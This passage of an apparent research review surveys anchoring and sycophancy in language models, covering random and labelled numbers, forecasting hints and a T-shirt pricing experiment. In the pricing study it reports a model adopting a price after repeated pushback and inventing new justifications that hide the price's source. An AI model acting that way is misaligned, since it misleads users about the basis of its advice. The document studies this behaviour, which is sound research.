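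One of the questions was "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?" Each model was given it in three versions: on its own, after "The slot machine stopped on 64", and after "The slot machine stopped on 79". The six models were small and open, three from the Llama family with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and three from the Qwen family with 7 billion. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text; an instruction-tuned model, also trained to follow requests; and a distilled model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

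Owusu and Feldman fixed nine candidate answers for each question, in this case 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. Instead of having the models write an answer, they calculated how probable each candidate was as a continuation of the prompt. They averaged over the tokens in each candidate so that longer numbers would not be at a disadvantage, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. The method involves no random draws, so the results do not vary between runs.

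To measure how much the slot machine changed these probabilities, they used the total variation distance:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities

Suppose a model gives 78 a probability of 40%, 79 a probability of 10%, and the other seven ages 50% between them. After the slot machine stops on 79, these become 35%, 25% and 40%, with each of the other seven ages losing some probability. The changes are 5, 15 and 10 points, which add up to 30. The formula halves this sum because it counts each moved point twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The result is 0.15, meaning that 15% of the probability has moved to 79 from the other answers.

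The distance doesn't show which way the probability moved, so Owusu and Feldman also checked the direction. In 82.5% of cases, the average answer moved towards the anchor. The instruction-tuned Qwen model was an exception after low anchors, when its average answer moved towards the number exactly half the time. The anchor sentence changed those answers, but not in a consistent direction. Some of the change may have come from the mention of a slot machine rather than from the number, because the version used for comparison had no such sentence.

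### Certain answers and correct answers

Owusu and Feldman define a model's certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities it gives without an anchor (0.40 in the example above). Accuracy depends on how close the average answer is to the truth. A model can be certain but inaccurate, for instance by giving 90% to the age of 70.

The anchor shifted a model's answers less when the model was more certain. For each standard deviation increase in certainty, the total variation distance was 0.037 lower on average, meaning that about 4 percentage points less of the probability moved. After controlling for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference (p = 0.48). The main results held in a repeat analysis with 99 questions. A model that is sure Gandhi died at 70 therefore seems to resist the anchor about as well as one that is equally sure of the correct age, 78.

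Part of the reason may be arithmetic. Suppose the slot-machine sentence always triples the odds of the number it mentions. If a model gave 79 a probability of 10%, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which raises the probability to 25%. If the model gave another age almost all of the probability and 79 only 1%, tripling the odds raises 79 to about 3%. The log-odds shift is 1.10 in both cases, but the probability rises by 15 percentage points in the first and only about 2 in the second. The calculation is the same whether or not the model's most probable answer is correct.

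So despite this result, a model may give the irrelevant number as much weight when it is certain as when it is unsure, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Testing this would require checking whether the log-odds shift also shrinks as certainty rises, which total variation distance can't show.

The link was stronger in models with further training. It was negligible across the two base models, at 0.012 per standard deviation of certainty, but about 0.084 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in the distilled ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use certainty as a warning sign, since the chatbots people use have all had such training. (Owusu and Feldman also report a regression for each model separately, with its own constant for every question. I​n such a regression the constants should absorb certainty completely, because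 a model has only one certainty value per question. It is hard to know what those coefficients mean, and the pooled results are the ones to rely on.)

### Why high numbers pulled harder

High anchors moved more probability than low ones in nearly all the models, and the difference was largest when certainty was moderate. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are generally more sensitive to a number that extends the range of answers upwards, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

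The choice of anchors might explain part of the high anchor's larger effect. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is one year from the truth and the low anchor of 64 is fourteen years away. A model with a roughly correct estimate of his age at death will already assign a fair amount of probability to 79 and very little to 64. If mentioning an anchor triples its odds in both cases, far more probability moves to 79. This can't be the whole explanation, since the high anchor is further from the truth in another question from the same collection, where the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. An experimenter could settle the matter by choosing high and low anchors to which the model assigns equal probability beforehand.

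If the asymmetry carried over to forecasts, frightening statistics would distort them more than reassuring ones would. Forecasts of unlikely events also have more room to err upwards. A low number can reduce a forecast of 15% by at most 15 percentage points, while a high number could in principle raise it by 85.

### How the number reaches the answer

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to examine the internal activity of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. They first ran a prompt normally and recorded the activity at every layer. They then ran it again with random noise added to selected words, including the anchor, and the noise changed the answer. Finally, they restored the recorded activity for one word at one layer and measured how much of the original answer returned. If much of it returned, the model was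 using information about that word at that layer.

For the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the layers, and mostly less than the subject of the question did. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered, which is some evidence against the idea that a model adjusts its estimate only to stay consistent with what it has just said. For the irrelevant statements, the number also had some influence, but less than the subject of the question.

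Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens in the early layers. But they traced only ten questions in a single model, and chose questions on which that model was already anchored. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it was not anchored, and suggest that other information dilutes the number's influence as the model reasons. That could be right, but the evidence is only a correlation, and a model can mention something in its reasoning that has no effect on its forecast, as GPT did with asbestos and leaded petrol.

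In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the effect of an unrelated number using only the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. The prompts imitate the wheel of fortune experiment and have four parts, each of which can be included or left out: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the number. For each possible answer from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much adding the number changed the logarithm of that answer's probability, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three parts. This average is a Banzhaf value, a measure used in the study of voting power to show how much difference one voter makes.

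In six small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, a high number usually led to a higher estimate. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically shifted the estimate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The number's average contribution, measured by Banzhaf values, often did not follow the same pattern. In GPT-Neo, an early open model, high anchors frequently raised the estimate even though the number's average contribution was smaller than with low anchors.

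Valencia-Clavijo averages a number's contributions over all 101 possible answers. If the number raises the log-probability of every high answer and lowers that of every low answer by the same amount, its average contribution is about zero, even though the estimate has risen. The average therefore shows whether the number makes percentages in general more probable, but it is a poor guide to whether the number raises or lowers the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the internal mechanism.

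*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) provides the most detailed look at what happens inside the models. Four Llama and Qwen models answered 100 questions, each converted to multiple choice with nine options. The comparison prompt fixes the problem of the missing sentence by still saying that the slot machine stopped, with a row of X's in place of the number. The number still moved all four models' answers in the expected direction, so mentioning a slot machine can't by itself explain the effect.

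Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network of connected components and combined two runs, keeping a chosen set of connections as they were in the run with X's and setting everything else as it was in the run with the number. If the chosen connections are responsible for the effect, the correct answer should regain its lead over the anchor. They gave higher scores to selection methods that recovered more of the lead with fewer parts. The best method for choosing connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1, while methods that chose whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71, and choosing connections at random scored about 0.25 to 0.33. There seems to be no single component that one could remove to stop the anchoring.

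High and low numbers affect a model's answer through mostly the same connections. When Owusu and colleagues selected the 5% of connections that mattered most for high numbers and the 5% that mattered most for low numbers, about two thirds were the same, whereas two random selections would share only 5%. The important connections were in the earlier layers of the Llama models, which fits what Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

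Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the lead that the correct answer had lost because of a low number. The top 5% identified in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% when used in the base model. A repair that works on one version of a model might therefore fail on another.

These experiments show that particular connections can carry the effect of an irrelevant number in a multiple-choice test. The same connections may also carry useful numbers, such as a base rate, from the prompt to the forecast. Owusu and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared the irrelevant number only with a row of X's, not with a useful one. If the connections do carry useful numbers, blocking them would make the model worse at using evidence.

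### From facts to forecasts

A model may have learned Gandhi's age at death, but it can't have learned whether Apollo will withdraw its share listing next March. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how much this difference could matter. On general-knowledge questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model more or less repeated the anchor.

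Bose points out that this may be sensible, since the anchor is the only number the model has when the quantity is invented. A forecast is an intermediate case, because the model knows enough about companies that list their shares to have a reasonable starting point but doesn't know the answer. Bose did not test questions about which the model has partial knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show where between 0 and 1 a forecast would fall.

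The link between certainty and resistance roughly suggests which forecasts might move most. Certainty here means how reliably the model writes the same number, so a model that always writes "50%" could be harder to move than one whose forecasts vary between 3% and 12%. Someone without access to the model's token probabilities could estimate this by asking the question 50 times without the unrelated number and counting how often the most common forecast appears. Nobody seems to have checked whether that count predicts anchoring in forecasts.

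The answer format is another obstacle. When Owusu and colleagues reduced the number of options from nine to two, the share of questions on which the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors fell from 66% to 2%. For the base Llama model, it rose only from 85% to 87%. The nine options also always included the anchor itself, which made it an easy answer to move to. A model that writes its own forecast can choose any percentage, and it usually writes several paragraphs first. That might weaken the anchor's effect, or it might give the model more chances to use the number in its argument.

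Nearly all the detailed work is on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the systems people now ask for forecasts. The table suggests that larger models are less affected by irrelevant statements, but Kraishan's results suggest that newer models still show anchoring. The set-up can matter as much as the model. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tried 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, system prompt, question and distance of the anchor, among other things. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A single figure from these experiments, such as GPT-4o's 0.34, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect on a forecast about Apollo.

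These experiments also measure how far an answer moves towards a number that could itself be the answer, and the story of the failed Moon landing doesn't supply one. If the story raises the forecast, it must do so in some other way, perhaps through its theme of failure. The anchoring results show that text unrelated to the question can influence a model, but they give no reason to expect a story to have an effect of the same size, or any effect.

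Most precedents contain numbers. The story of Apollo 13 includes the 13 in the mission's name, the year 1970 and the three astronauts. If the story lowered a forecast from 15% to 14%, the cause could be the number 13 rather than anything that happened on the mission. An experimenter can check by giving the model a version without numbers, about a Moon mission that had to turn back after an explosion, and seeing whether the forecast still changes.

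## The same number described as random or as reliable

A model that moves towards a number in the prompt may have a good reason to, because people rarely mention numbers at random. If someone asks whether the chance that Apollo withdraws its share listing is above or below 40%, they may have heard the figure from a banker, and they probably don't think it absurd. A model that would otherwise have forecast 15% could sensibly raise its forecast a little. The same reasoning applies to precedents, since a user who brings up Apollo 13 may know of trouble at the company and be hinting at it.

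People's responses to anchors fit this defence fairly well. Anchors strongly affect estimates of daily births in the United States, which most people have no idea about, but only slightly affect estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. Someone who treated the anchor as evidence would show the same pattern, because evidence counts for more when a person knows little else about the quantity.

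An experimenter can take the defence away by saying that the number is random. A random-number generator is as likely to produce 40 when Apollo is about to withdraw as when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay where it was. (A very suspicious reader could still doubt the label, especially if the "random" number looks like a plausible answer.)

Experiments on whether random numbers influence people have given mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave estimates that followed the number on a wheel of fortune. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had business students consider a price made from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and students with higher digits then offered more for goods such as wine. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012, and Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020, generated the number by rolling dice in front of their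 participants and found no effect. Perhaps the dice convinced people that the number meant nothing, but the difference could also be that these participants were selling goods rather than buying them. Misplaced trust in the number can't fully explain its influence. About a third of Chapman and Johnson's participants in 1999 said they had considered the numbers informative, but their answers were much less closely related to the numbers than everyone else's were.

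### One number with two labels

In a November 2026 study, Jhang tested the defence on language models by giving them identical numbers with different labels. The closest earlier work Jhang cites is *AnchorBench* (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026), which separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

The test has 50 questions with known numerical answers, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' SynAnchors. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. For a river 600 km long, the anchors would be 900 and 400. One version of the prompt describes the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. Another attributes the same number to a "reliable reference source". The models also answer each question without an anchor, and each prompt starts a new conversation.

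Jhang describes the higher-or-lower question only for the random version, so the two prompts may differ in more than the label. But that question should make a model follow the random number more, so it can't explain why a model would follow the random number less than the reliable one.

The measure is a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

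Logarithms compare ratios, so 900 and 400 count as equally far from 600. Apart from rounding, the bottom of the fraction is always the logarithm of 2.25, or about 0.81. As before, an index of 0 means no pull and 1 a full one. Selectivity is then a subtraction:

selectivity = index with the reliable label − index with the random label

Suppose a model estimates the river's length at 630 km after a random 900 and at 600 km after a random 400. The logarithms of its estimates differ by 0.049, which gives an index of 0.06. When the same numbers are described as reliable, it answers 750 km and 500 km. Those logarithms differ by 0.405, so the index is 0.50 and the selectivity is 0.44. A selectivity of 0 would mean the label made no difference, and a negative value would mean the model followed the random number more closely than the reliable one.

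### What five models did with the labels

Jhang ran the test on five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over the questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column shows how often each model answered correctly in a preliminary round without an anchor.

| Model | Answers already known | Index, random number | Index, reliable source | Selectivity |
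|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
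| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | −1.32 (−2.85 to 0.04) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved their forecasts almost halfway toward the number when it was described as coming from a reliable source, but hardly at all on average when it was described as random. The description would have made no difference if the models followed numbers mechanically.

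Qwen3-8B's estimates show the opposite pattern, but the intervals suggest that this may be due to chance. Its index of 0.95 for the random number means an almost total pull towards that number, and its negative index for the reliable source means that its forecast moved away from that source's number. It would be odd for a forecast to move towards a random number and away from one in a reference book. The interval for the random number includes 0, so the data are compatible with no pull towards it at all.

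The index is very sensitive to unstable answers, because the two anchors are close together. Suppose Qwen3-8B is guessing the river's length, and happens to answer 5,000 km after the high anchor and 500 km after the low one. The index is then 2.84, nearly three times what copying the anchors would give. Swapping the two answers gives −2.84. Judging by the width of the interval, the index had a standard deviation of roughly 4.4 across questions. The main analysis also uses only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't average out this randomness.

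The same problem affects gpt-oss-120B. Its average of 0.04 looks as reassuring as Sonnet's, but the interval runs from −0.92 to 0.97, so the model could have ignored the random numbers or nearly copied them. Medians, which Bose reported, would probably have been a better choice here too, because a few extreme answers barely affect them.

### Correct answers, kept and abandoned

Questions with familiar answers are a weak test of anchoring, because a model that knows the length of the river can answer without relying on a random number. To check for this, Jhang had each model give 20 estimates without an anchor before the main experiment, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 16 right. Jhang therefore decided in advance to treat the anchoring results for Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash as descriptive only. Jhang kept the formal test for Sonnet and found no significant pull from random numbers.

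Sol's average index could understate how much random numbers affect it on questions it can't answer. If Sol ignores random numbers on the 80% of questions it can answer, its average index is only a fifth of its index on the others. The upper end of the interval for that average is 0.09, so by this rough calculation its index on the questions it can't answer could be about 0.45, which is as high as the usual figure for people.

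The known answers also make the effect of the reliable label more worrying. If Sol had kept every answer it knew, the average index of 0.43 would have had to come entirely from the remaining fifth of the questions. Those questions would have needed an average index above 2, but copying the anchor exactly gives only 1. So unless the main questions were much harder than the preliminary ones, Sol must often have moved partly or entirely from a correct answer to a wrong number labelled reliable. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash barely moved on average and had a selectivity of about zero. This is not necessarily a poor result, since, as Jhang points out, a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore both anchors. High selectivity shows that a model responds to the stated source, which can make its answers worse when the source is wrong.

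No model has the answer in advance when asked whether Apollo will withdraw its listing, so forecasting questions are more like the ones Sol couldn't answer. Bose's invented quantities are the extreme case. Telling gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in an anchoring experiment didn't weaken the anchor's effect on its answers about them.

An experimenter could repeat Jhang's test with forecasting questions, using log-odds instead of logarithms. Suppose a model forecasts a 14% chance of withdrawal after seeing a random 10%, and 16% after a random 30%. The forecasts differ by 0.157 in log-odds and the anchors by 1.350, so the index is 0.12. If the same anchors came from a bank with a good record and the forecasts were 12% and 22%, the index would be 0.54 and the selectivity 0.42. The model couldn't have memorised the outcome, so a low index for the random number would be much better evidence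 than Sol's −0.03.

### Advice and labels chosen at random

Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to this, because the answers are probabilities and there is no fact to remember. The models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions between two options, about such things as insurance add-ons and software settings, and gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person. In some versions, one option was the person's current arrangement or came preselected, and the prompt said that this had been assigned at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option.

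The effect is the model's probability when the option has the label or recommendation, minus its probability when the other option has it. The adviser's recommendation made a difference of 50 percentage points for Sol and gpt-oss-120B, 53 for Sonnet, 65 for Qwen3-8B, and 66 and 72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort. The random labels made an average difference of less than 2 points in every case. For Sol and both versions of Gemini, preselecting an option had no effect at all. (The averages for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B are less certain, and a difference of several points would be compatible with the data.)

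On this test, Qwen3-8B's answers clearly differed depending on whether the number was described as advice or as random, which is another reason to doubt that random numbers influence it more than reliable ones. Its extreme answers can distort the results less here because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Nobody can say which models trusted the adviser too much without knowing how often the adviser is right. A difference of 50 points could mean 75% for the recommended option and 25% for the other. From a starting point of 50%, that is a likelihood ratio of 3, which would be right for an adviser who picks the better option three times out of four. A difference of 72 points could mean 86% and 14%, or a likelihood ratio of about 6.

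The prompts stated that these labels were random, but a user who brings up Apollo 13 is unlikely to add that the story is irrelevant. Jhang's results show that newer models can mostly disregard something when the prompt explains why it carries no information. With an unrelated precedent such as the Moon landing, the model would have to infer that it is irrelevant without that explanation.

### When the prompt gives away the outcome

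What the prompt says about a piece of information also mattered in an experiment on hindsight. The models first rated the probability of two possible outcomes in each of 90 everyday situations. They were then told which outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted. In one version, the prompt also told them to ignore the outcome.

With that instruction, Sol's average probability for the outcome was about 2 points lower than its original forecast. Removing the instruction raised the probability by 48 points. The difference was between 50 and 54 points for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B, but 11 for Gemini at low effort, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Gemini at high effort. Without the instruction, Sol may have interpreted the question as being about what had actually happened.

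These outcomes belonged to the situation in question, so they were directly relevant. Telling a model to ignore an unrelated precedent could still carry a similar risk of overcorrection. With the instruction, the averages for five of the six set-ups fell 2 to 8 points below the original forecasts. The models may have overcorrected, although Jhang lists other possible causes, such as random variation in the original forecasts.

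### Base rates in a table and in a story

A model that ignored every number in the prompt would resist random anchors but be useless for forecasting, so Jhang also tested whether the models could use a base rate. In one kind of problem, the base rate is 10%, and a test detects 90% of real cases but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 10, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so the correct probability that the case is real is 50%. With a base rate of 1%, it is 8.3%.

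All six set-ups were almost perfect. Even Qwen3-8B was off by only 0.02 percentage points on average. Whether the prompt gave percentages or counts out of 10,000 made almost no difference.

These prompts set out the numbers in a structured form. In a follow-up, Jhang hid the same kind of problem in a story, and Qwen3-8B's average error rose to 33 points when it answered on the usual scale from 0 to 100. In 14 of 32 answers, it gave one of the three percentages from the story instead of combining them. On the same kind of problem, gpt-oss-120B was off by about 0.3 points. The follow-up used only eight stories and accessed the models through different services, so its results are only loosely comparable with those of the first experiment. But a forecasting prompt usually looks more like the story. For example, a news article might mention halfway through that 3 of 20 similar companies withdrew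 their filings, next to several less useful percentages.

### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang also tested a possible remedy, which is to ask for five estimates and average them using weights the model assigns. One question asked how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drove a long-haul truck for a living and belonged to a local birdwatching club. Sol answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, for an average of 1.925%.

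The format had no consistent effect on anchoring. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and both changes could be due to chance. The interval for gpt-oss-120B narrowed considerably, from between −0.92 and 0.97 to between 0.03 and 0.42. Its answers seem to have been steadier with five estimates than with one, which made a small pull toward the random numbers detectable.

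On the everyday decisions, the format weakened the effect of good information. The adviser's influence fell from 50 points to 27 for gpt-oss-120B and from 64 to 36 for Qwen3-8B, but hardly changed for Sol. The random labels, which had no clear effect on gpt-oss-120B's single answers, now made a difference of 4 to 5 points. So gpt-oss-120B became less selective, though a researcher who looked only at its smaller response to advice might have thought it had become more stable.

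Asking for weights also made arithmetic worse. In a later preregistered test on four other set-ups, including Qwen3-8B, the average error on base-rate problems was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for several estimates without weights and 10.5 for several with weights. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so asking for weights must have made the estimates themselves worse. When the prompt asked the models to work through the arithmetic before giving a single answer, the error fell to 0.8 points.

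## Expert hints, users' wishes and a change of tone

Jhang's prompts specified whether a number was random or reliable. Ordinary prompts rarely do, so the model has to infer how much the person who supplied the number knows. That person may be the user, who may want a particular answer. Other prompts add only a cheerful or gloomy sentence, with no number or opinion. How far the forecast should move depends on how much evidence the added text contains. Some experiments on these prompts didn't control for this, so their results are easy to misread.

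### Tom, Sally and the weather in Ottawa

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like share prices, flight times and the weather. Every prompt included a first hint, usually a recent value, and some added a second hint, either a low or a high number. The models answered each version 30 times.

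In 42 of the questions, the second hint was a fact. For Tesla's share price next Tuesday at 1 pm, the first hint was the price at the same hour a week earlier, $334.34, and the second was either that day's low of $326.00 or its high of $343.55. In another 12 questions, the second hint was a prediction by someone from the game. For the temperature in Ottawa, the first hint was the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the second was either Tom's prediction of 60°F or Sally's prediction of 76°F.

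These 54 questions and three models give 162 comparisons between the answers after a low and a high hint. Lou and Sun count only 11 in which the answer was lower after the high hint, 9 of them from GPT-3.5. Their tables show three more, all with differences of 0.04 or less, and eight differences that round to zero. If the hints had no effect, about half the comparisons should have shown a lower answer after the high hint, so the answers clearly tended to follow the hints, even though many of the differences are small.

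The predictions had a much stronger effect than the facts. On the Tesla question, GPT-4o's average answers after the low and the high were $3.86 apart, or 22% of the gap between the hints. On the Ottawa question, its average answers were 15.3 degrees apart, and Tom's and Sally's predictions were 16 degrees apart. On 8 of the 12 questions with predictions, the gap between GPT-4o's answers was at least 88% of the gap between the predictions, so it more or less copied whichever one it saw.

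Some movement was justified. Tom may have looked at a weather forecast, which would be better evidence than last Sunday's temperature. (*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models also stay close to betting-market prices in the prompt, which are usually good evidence.) But the prompts gave no information about Tom's or Sally's record, and a forecaster who adopts either prediction in full treats that person as nearly infallible. Once the model knows Tesla's share price at 1 pm, the daily low and high add very little evidence, so even a shift of 22% looks too large.

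Lou and Sun report no significant anchoring on the remaining eight questions, which had what they call irrelevant hints. Only the first hint was irrelevant, though, so this result doesn't show that models ignore unrelated material. One question was how many upvotes a post would get in an online forum. The first hint was the forum's number of subscribers, 25,200. The second was either the lowest or the highest number of upvotes for the last ten posts, 510 or 628, which is very useful for the forecast. When GPT-4 had only the subscriber count, its answers had a standard deviation of more than 3,000 upvotes. With so much noise, we can't expect to detect the effect of two hints only 118 upvotes apart.

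In *Review of: "Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models"*, Aksoy (2025) objects that Lou and Sun don't describe how they sorted the hints into facts, expert opinions and irrelevant ones, and that no second person checked the sorting. The forum question shows why this matters. Aksoy also points out that Lou and Sun ran dozens of significance tests without correcting for their number. That is a fair complaint about individual questions, but it hardly affects the count of 11 in 162, which doesn't depend on a significance threshold.

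### Telling a model to ignore the expert

Lou and Sun then tried four remedies on the 12 questions with predictions, asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the hint, or to reflect on their answer and correct it. None of these worked reliably. When the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the prediction about Ottawa, the gap between its answers was 15.6 degrees, compared with 15.3 without the instruction. The same instruction cut the gap by more than half on another question and nearly doubled it on a third. The instruction also described the hint as coming from an expert, which probably made it less effective. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6.1 Sol followed a similar instruction in Jhang's hindsight experiment.

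A fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both predictions at once. It then forecast 68.5°F for Ottawa, almost the same as its 68°F without any prediction. The answer stayed close to the original on eight of the 12 questions, and on all eight the two predictions lay on either side of the original answer. On the other four, the answer still moved a long way, in one case from 16 to 22.

Lou and Sun conclude that users should collect hints from several angles, which is sensible advice when the hints come from people who know different things. But GPT-4 seems to have settled somewhere between the two numbers, so the hints cancelled out only when they happened to err in opposite directions. Adding Apollo 11 to a prompt that already mentions Apollo 13 might also cancel a shift without making either story relevant. Lou and Sun also judged success by how close GPT-4's answer was to the one it gave when shown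 no predictions, not by how close it was to the actual weather in Ottawa.

### An intern's price for a T-shirt

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reported a much larger experiment on who makes a suggestion and when. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini played a pricing strategist recommending a launch price for an organic cotton T-shirt. The prompt listed the $12 unit cost, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

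Other prompts added one sentence, such as a statement that an intern on the team had suggested $78. This raised Claude's average by $5.17, about a third of the way to $78. When the suggestion came from the consulting firm McKinsey instead, the average rose by $8.46, more than half of the way. GPT moved almost 90% of the way to a suggested price of $70, and it hardly mattered who had suggested it. Absurd prices had less influence on both models. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average by only $0.48 and GPT's by $5.55.

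The researchers also tested a suggestion of $58, which was GPT's own median recommendation. When the suggestion came from an intern, GPT's average rose by $6.07 to about $63, well past the suggested price. Anchoring would have pulled the answer towards $58, so mentioning the intern must have changed it in some other way. An experiment on forecasts could include the same check by telling the model that a colleague also puts the chance of withdrawal at 15%.

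The timing of the suggestion mattered even more. In a second version, the model first recommended a price on its own. The next message asked whether it was sure and said that an intern, McKinsey or another source had suggested a different price. If the model didn't adopt the suggested price, it received up to four more messages that repeated the suggestion more forcefully. The table shows how often the two models recommended exactly the suggested price, averaged over all sources.

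| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: suggestion in first prompt | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: suggestion in first prompt | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
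| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 / $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After a single challenge, Claude nearly always adopted a price of $52 or $78, no matter who had suggested it. GPT still distinguished between sources, adopting $70 in 15% of conversations when an intern suggested it and in 67% when McKinsey did.

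Claude also rewrote its reasons. In one conversation it recommended $48 for a shirt and called this a competitive price for a premium basic. When it was told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and said that the cotton, certification and guarantee put the shirt in the luxury tier. None of those details was new. Someone who read only the second answer couldn't tell that the price came from an intern.

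Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute these changes to the question "Are you sure?", but their experiment always paired it with a rival price and its source. They didn't test the question alone, so one can't tell how much of the effect comes from the expression of doubt. The extra message itself could also be a cause. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) found that putting a neutral user message before standard tests of bias was enough to change the average amount of bias in all eight of the older models they tested, usually upwards. But it made almost no difference to anchoring, so the extra message probably explains little of Claude's behaviour here.

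The suggestions contained some evidence, because McKinsey presumably knows something about prices, but none came with a reason. The effect of repetition is the clearest sign of an unjustified shift. Repeating that the same source suggested $160 adds no evidence, yet across all the sources, the share of conversations in which Claude adopted that price rose from 13% after one challenge to 83% after up to five.

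A price is also a decision, and a manager who insists on $100 may have the authority to set it, in which case a model that gives in is partly following orders. Nobody has the authority to decide the probability that Apollo withdraws its listing, so a model might resist pressure more when it makes a forecast. Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test this.

### Does the model want to please?

A model that moves towards the user's view may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that match what the user appears to believe or want. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and companies train models on those ratings. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation puts too much weight on the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to almost any claim in the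 prompt, including a user's opinion.

One study gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions that they could already answer, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The claim changed more answers when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more again when it came from a credible source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

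Shapira and colleagues then varied who would see the answer. Some prompts said that the user would see it, and others that only an independent grader would. If the models were being polite, the user's mistaken belief should have mattered less when the user couldn't see the reply. It had about the same effect in both cases. (Both versions also said that the score depended only on being correct, which may have discouraged politeness from the start.)

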